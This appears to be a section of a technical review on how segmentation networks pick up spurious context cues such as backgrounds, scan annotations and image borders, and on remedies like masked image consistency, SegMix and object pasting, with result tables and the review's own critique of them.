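| Encoder and training | Birds, 50% | Birds, 95% | Cats and dogs, 50% | Cats and dogs, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 5.7% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| ResNet-50, Dice and cross-entropy | 5.3% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, Group DRO | 5.4% | 11.7% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50, background CutMix | 5.1% | 11.7% | 14.9% | 11.1% |
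| MiT-B2, cross-entropy | 6.1% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| MiT-B2, Dice and cross-entropy | 3.6% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| MiT-B2, Group DRO | 4.5% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| MiT-B2, background CutMix | 3.9% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 7.7% |

On the bird images, the stronger association increased flips in all eight rows. On the cat and dog images, flips fell in two of the eight rows, although the paper's summary is that a stronger association "consistently amplified flips".

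The summary refers to the unusual combinations, whereas the table averages over all four combinations, so flips may have risen for indoor dogs while falling for outdoor ones. Chance is another possible reason. The test set has only 500 images, and ResNet-50 with CutMix did unusually badly after balanced training, labelling 70% of the animal pixels correctly. Misses also mattered more in these photographs than in the bird pictures, outnumbering flips in 14 of the 16 results.

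The encoder made a large difference for cats and dogs. Under the strong association, MiT-B2 with cross-entropy flipped 3.3% of pixels, while ResNet-50 flipped 11.6%. Their rates were much closer for the birds.

### Removing the background or the animal

To find out where the flips came from, Achara and colleagues used the true outlines to fill either the animal or its background with an average colour. They then compared networks trained with the two associations.

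The stronger association increased flips the most when only the background was left, as expected if the network classified the bird from the scene. The outlines still visible in the fill do not easily explain the increase, because both networks received the same ones, although a duck's outline may be enough to suggest a waterbird.

When only the animal was left, flips also rose as the association strengthened, though less. The scene cannot have caused these errors directly, because it was no longer visible. The network may have learned less about the birds themselves, since the scene was enough to predict the right answer in 95% of the training images. Alternatively, a network that relies on backgrounds may respond badly to a grey one.

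Achara and colleagues also tested whether the setting could be predicted from the network's internal features. They averaged the encoder's features over the animal's pixels, reduced the averages to a few main components, and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from them. When the network had been trained with the 95% association, a few components were enough to predict the setting, more clearly for the birds than for the cats and dogs. The features at the bird's position therefore contain information about the scene. This is unsurprising, since these networks mix information widely, and it does not show that the label depends on that information.

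### What the remedies achieved

Neither Group DRO nor background CutMix came close to undoing the effect of the strong association. With ResNet-50 on the bird images, each lowered flips from 12.6% to 11.7%, the same figure as with the Dice loss, which ignores the setting. With MiT-B2, CutMix did not change flips on the birds, and Group DRO slightly increased them. Both methods increased MiT-B2's flips on cats and dogs.

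Balanced data worked much better for the birds, with flip rates between 3.6% and 6.1%. Group DRO may have helped so little partly because it can only give more weight to the 62 landbirds on water, not add more examples of them.

Achara and colleagues also propose a warning score for images that are likely to contain flips. It needs no true labels. At each pixel labelled as an animal, the probabilities of the two animals are rescaled so that they add up to 1. With a and b as the rescaled values, the risk is their entropy:

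risk = −(a × ln a + b × ln b)

If a pixel has probabilities of 0.45 for landbird, 0.45 for waterbird and 0.10 for background, then a and b are both 0.5 and the risk is 0.69, the maximum. With 0.90 for landbird and 0.05 for waterbird, the risk is 0.21. The image's score is the average risk over its pixels.

When the test images were sorted into ten equal groups by this score, flips were close to zero in the lowest-scoring groups and rose sharply in the highest. In networks trained with the 95% association, however, flips also appeared at lower scores. These networks make more flips overall, and a user who checked only the highest-scoring tenth of images would miss more of them. The score also cannot detect when a network is confidently wrong.

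### Marks on a scan and the edge of the frame

The clinicians' marks and the zero padding that Lin and colleagues studied also meet the criterion for a spurious cue, although neither is a neighbouring class.

In fetal ultrasound, a sonographer freezes a frame and then adds text and calipers, the markers used for measuring. These marks differ between views of the body, so they can help a network predict which structure is present. But they are absent while the sonographer is searching for the right view, which is when live segmentation would be useful.

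Inpainting over the marks lowered the Dice score most for the fetal head, but also by 4.5 points for the cervix, 3.2 for the abdomen and 2.0 for the femur.

Some of this loss could come from the inpainted repairs. Recordings of 110 examinations avoid that problem because they show the same frozen frame before and after a sonographer added real marks. The Dice score between the network's predictions for the two versions was 89.1% for heads and 82.4% for the cervix, where 100% would mean the marks changed nothing. A network trained on images without marks scored 98.4% and 97.0%, so the few pixels that the marks cover explain little of the change.

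A convolutional layer applies the same kernel everywhere, so without padding the network has no information about where in the image a pixel lies. With zero padding, the receptive field of a pixel near the border contains a band of zeros. In the skin photographs described earlier, pixels with that band in their receptive field were nearly always healthy skin.

To test whether a network had learned to link the image border with healthy skin, Lin and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, which often left the lesion at the edge. A network trained on the original photographs became less accurate with distance from the centre, while one trained on the quarters remained accurate throughout. Padding with a reflection of the image instead of zeros might weaken the shortcut, but Lin and colleagues prefer random cropping because it removes the link.

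The main danger in both cases is that the network fails to mark something that is there, whereas the typical error in the bird pictures was a flip.

Lin and colleagues left open whether transformers learn the same shortcut from their position codes, which record where each patch lies. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) reports that zero padding can also harm transformers by drawing their attention to empty areas. Of 247 test scans, 78% needed padding, and accuracy was somewhat lower in scans with more padding. The correlation was weak (−0.21) and does not show that the network expected tumours in the middle. *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the risk that a network will learn a position shortcut from scans that always have the spinal cord at the centre, and uses strong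 geometric changes to the training images to counter it.

Models that take a text prompt may have another shortcut, because a prompt derived from the annotation can reveal the extent of the target. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) examines this problem. One general check for such leaks is to withhold the image and see how much of the task a model can still solve.

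### Training a network to use more context

Context can also be the solution when two classes look alike. Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *MIC*, trained networks to use more of it. Their first author had also led the work on grid saliency. The method, masked image consistency, is for domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled images of one kind, such as scenes from a computer game, and has to work on unlabelled images of another, such as real streets. It has four steps:

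1. A teacher network labels the complete street image.
2. Random squares of 64×64 pixels, covering about 70% of the image, are blanked out.
3. A student network labels the masked image, and training penalises it for differing from the teacher, including in the hidden squares.
4. The teacher's weights become a running average of the student's.

The loss for the third step is:

loss = q × cross-entropy(student's prediction, teacher's labels)

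Here q is the share of pixels for which the teacher is highly confident, so doubtful labels count for less. The student has to use the area around a hidden square to label it correctly.

Adding the method to HRDA, the best earlier approach, raised mIoU from 73.8% to 75.9% when networks moved from the game GTA to Cityscapes, and from 55.9% to 60.2% when they moved from daytime Cityscapes to night scenes. In the first test, the classes that improved most were mainly those that are hard to tell apart locally. The IoU for sidewalk, which can look just like road, rose from 74.4% to 80.1%, while the IoU for sky rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%. This fits the earlier argument that context matters most where local evidence is weak.

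Hoyer and colleagues also hid one 256×256-pixel square at a time and scored only the labels inside it. The mIoU was 52.5% with their method and 22.8% without it. These scores measure how well each network predicts labels from context alone. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in what the two networks learned about context, because only the network trained with their method had blanked-out squares in its training images.

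Their other results show how the same training can teach a spurious cue. When they masked the game images instead of the real ones, the mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 73.8% to 71.1%. When the labelled images came from Cityscapes and the new ones showed real streets in bad weather, masking the labelled images raised the mIoU from 65.3% to 66.5%. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the arrangement of objects, which differs between the game and real streets but is similar in the two sets of real images.

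Some classes also got worse at night. The IoU for trucks fell from 75.5% to 64.2%, and Hoyer and colleagues suggest the network may have learned misleading context from too few examples. The IoU for traffic lights fell further, from 52.7% to 35.5%. When training used true labels for the target images, masking added only 0.3 points, so the method is mainly useful when those labels are missing.

In later work with a stronger pretrained network, masking still helped, but two other components of the original method no longer did. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024) used DINOv2 as the encoder for adaptation from GTA to Cityscapes. Masking raised the mIoU from 72.8% to 76.8%, or to 77.1% when it hid the transformer's patch features instead of pixels.

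Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, compared a full adaptation method, which includes masking, with training on the labelled images alone. Adaptation added 8.0 points on Cityscapes when GTA was the only labelled source and 1.8 points with three synthetic datasets, but it lowered the score by 0.3 with three varied sets of real street images. They did not test masking separately, but a network may already learn from varied labelled data much of the context that masking would otherwise supply.

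### Mixing images and changing the partners

Masking removes local evidence so that the network has to use the surroundings. *SegMix* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) adds conflicting evidence instead. Each training image is blended with a faint overlay of another image whose classes often appear alongside those in the first. The network has to label both images separately. It then trains on normal images again.

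On Pascal VOC, this raised the mIoU of a network with a ResNet-101 backbone from 77.1% to 78.9%. Mixup, which blends whole images at random, lowered it to 76.2%, and CutMix, which also combines images at random, lowered it to 76.7%. A version of SegMix that paired all classes with equal frequency reached 77.9%.

SegMix also beat the original network on images whose classes rarely appear together, even though blending common partners might be expected to strengthen the network's reliance on them. This is possibly because, when a person and a motorbike overlap as two faint pictures, knowing that they often appear together does not show which pixels belong to which. Mixup was competitive on some of these images too, so choosing common partners may not be essential.

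Islam and colleagues also compared objects that appeared with and without a person. For bicycles, the original network's IoU was 77.7% with a person and 60.4% without. SegMix changed these figures to 79.3% and 60.2%, so it did not help with bicycles that appeared without a person. Horses, motorbikes and cars scored higher without a person even before SegMix, perhaps because people hide parts of them. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of context and occlusion, and each group has only 20 to 45 images.

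Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested newer models in a similar way, though on object detection and classification rather than segmentation. They measure how typical a pair of classes is by comparing how often the two appear together with what chance would predict:

typicality = ln(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −ln P(both)

The value runs from −1 for pairs that never appear together to 1 for pairs that always do. If two classes each appear in 10% of images and together in 5%, the value is 0.54. If they appear together in only 0.1%, it is −0.33.

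On COCO photographs, the models scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower when an object appeared with atypical partners than with typical ones. More training data did not remove the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on about five times as many images. Photographs with unusual partners may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes. People recognised the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects it never appears with in COCO. Between the same two conditions, the recognition rate of a version of DINOv3 fine-tuned on COCO fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

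They then pasted extra objects into the training images, choosing atypical partners for the largest object in each image. The table gives results for DINOv3. The overall score is F1, which accounts for both false and missed labels. Each gap is the score with typical partners minus the score with atypical ones.

| Training images | Overall score, COCO | Gap, COCO | Gap, artificial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
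| Standard | 81.9 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Mixup | 82.2 | 4.2 | 17.5 |
| Mosaic (several images joined) | 69.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Pasted objects, chosen without regard to partners | 82.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Pasted objects, atypical partners | 82.5 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Pasting objects almost entirely closed the gap on the artificial scenes, but choosing atypical partners contributed little. On real photographs, most of the gap remained. Mosaic reduced it mainly by making the model worse overall.

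Li and colleagues used their edited photographs, in which a similar object replaces the original, both to train and to test a segmentation model. The model learned to mark an object that was present and to return an empty mask for one that was not. They scored its errors by the area it wrongly marked, with a higher penalty for marking the other object. When only the prompt was wrong, the error score was 0.106, compared with 0.198 for the best earlier model. When the prompt stayed the same and the object in the picture changed, it was 0.405, compared with 0.430. Training on the edited photographs therefore improved the model's ability to reject a wrong prompt much more than its ability to detect that an object was missing from its usual surroundings.
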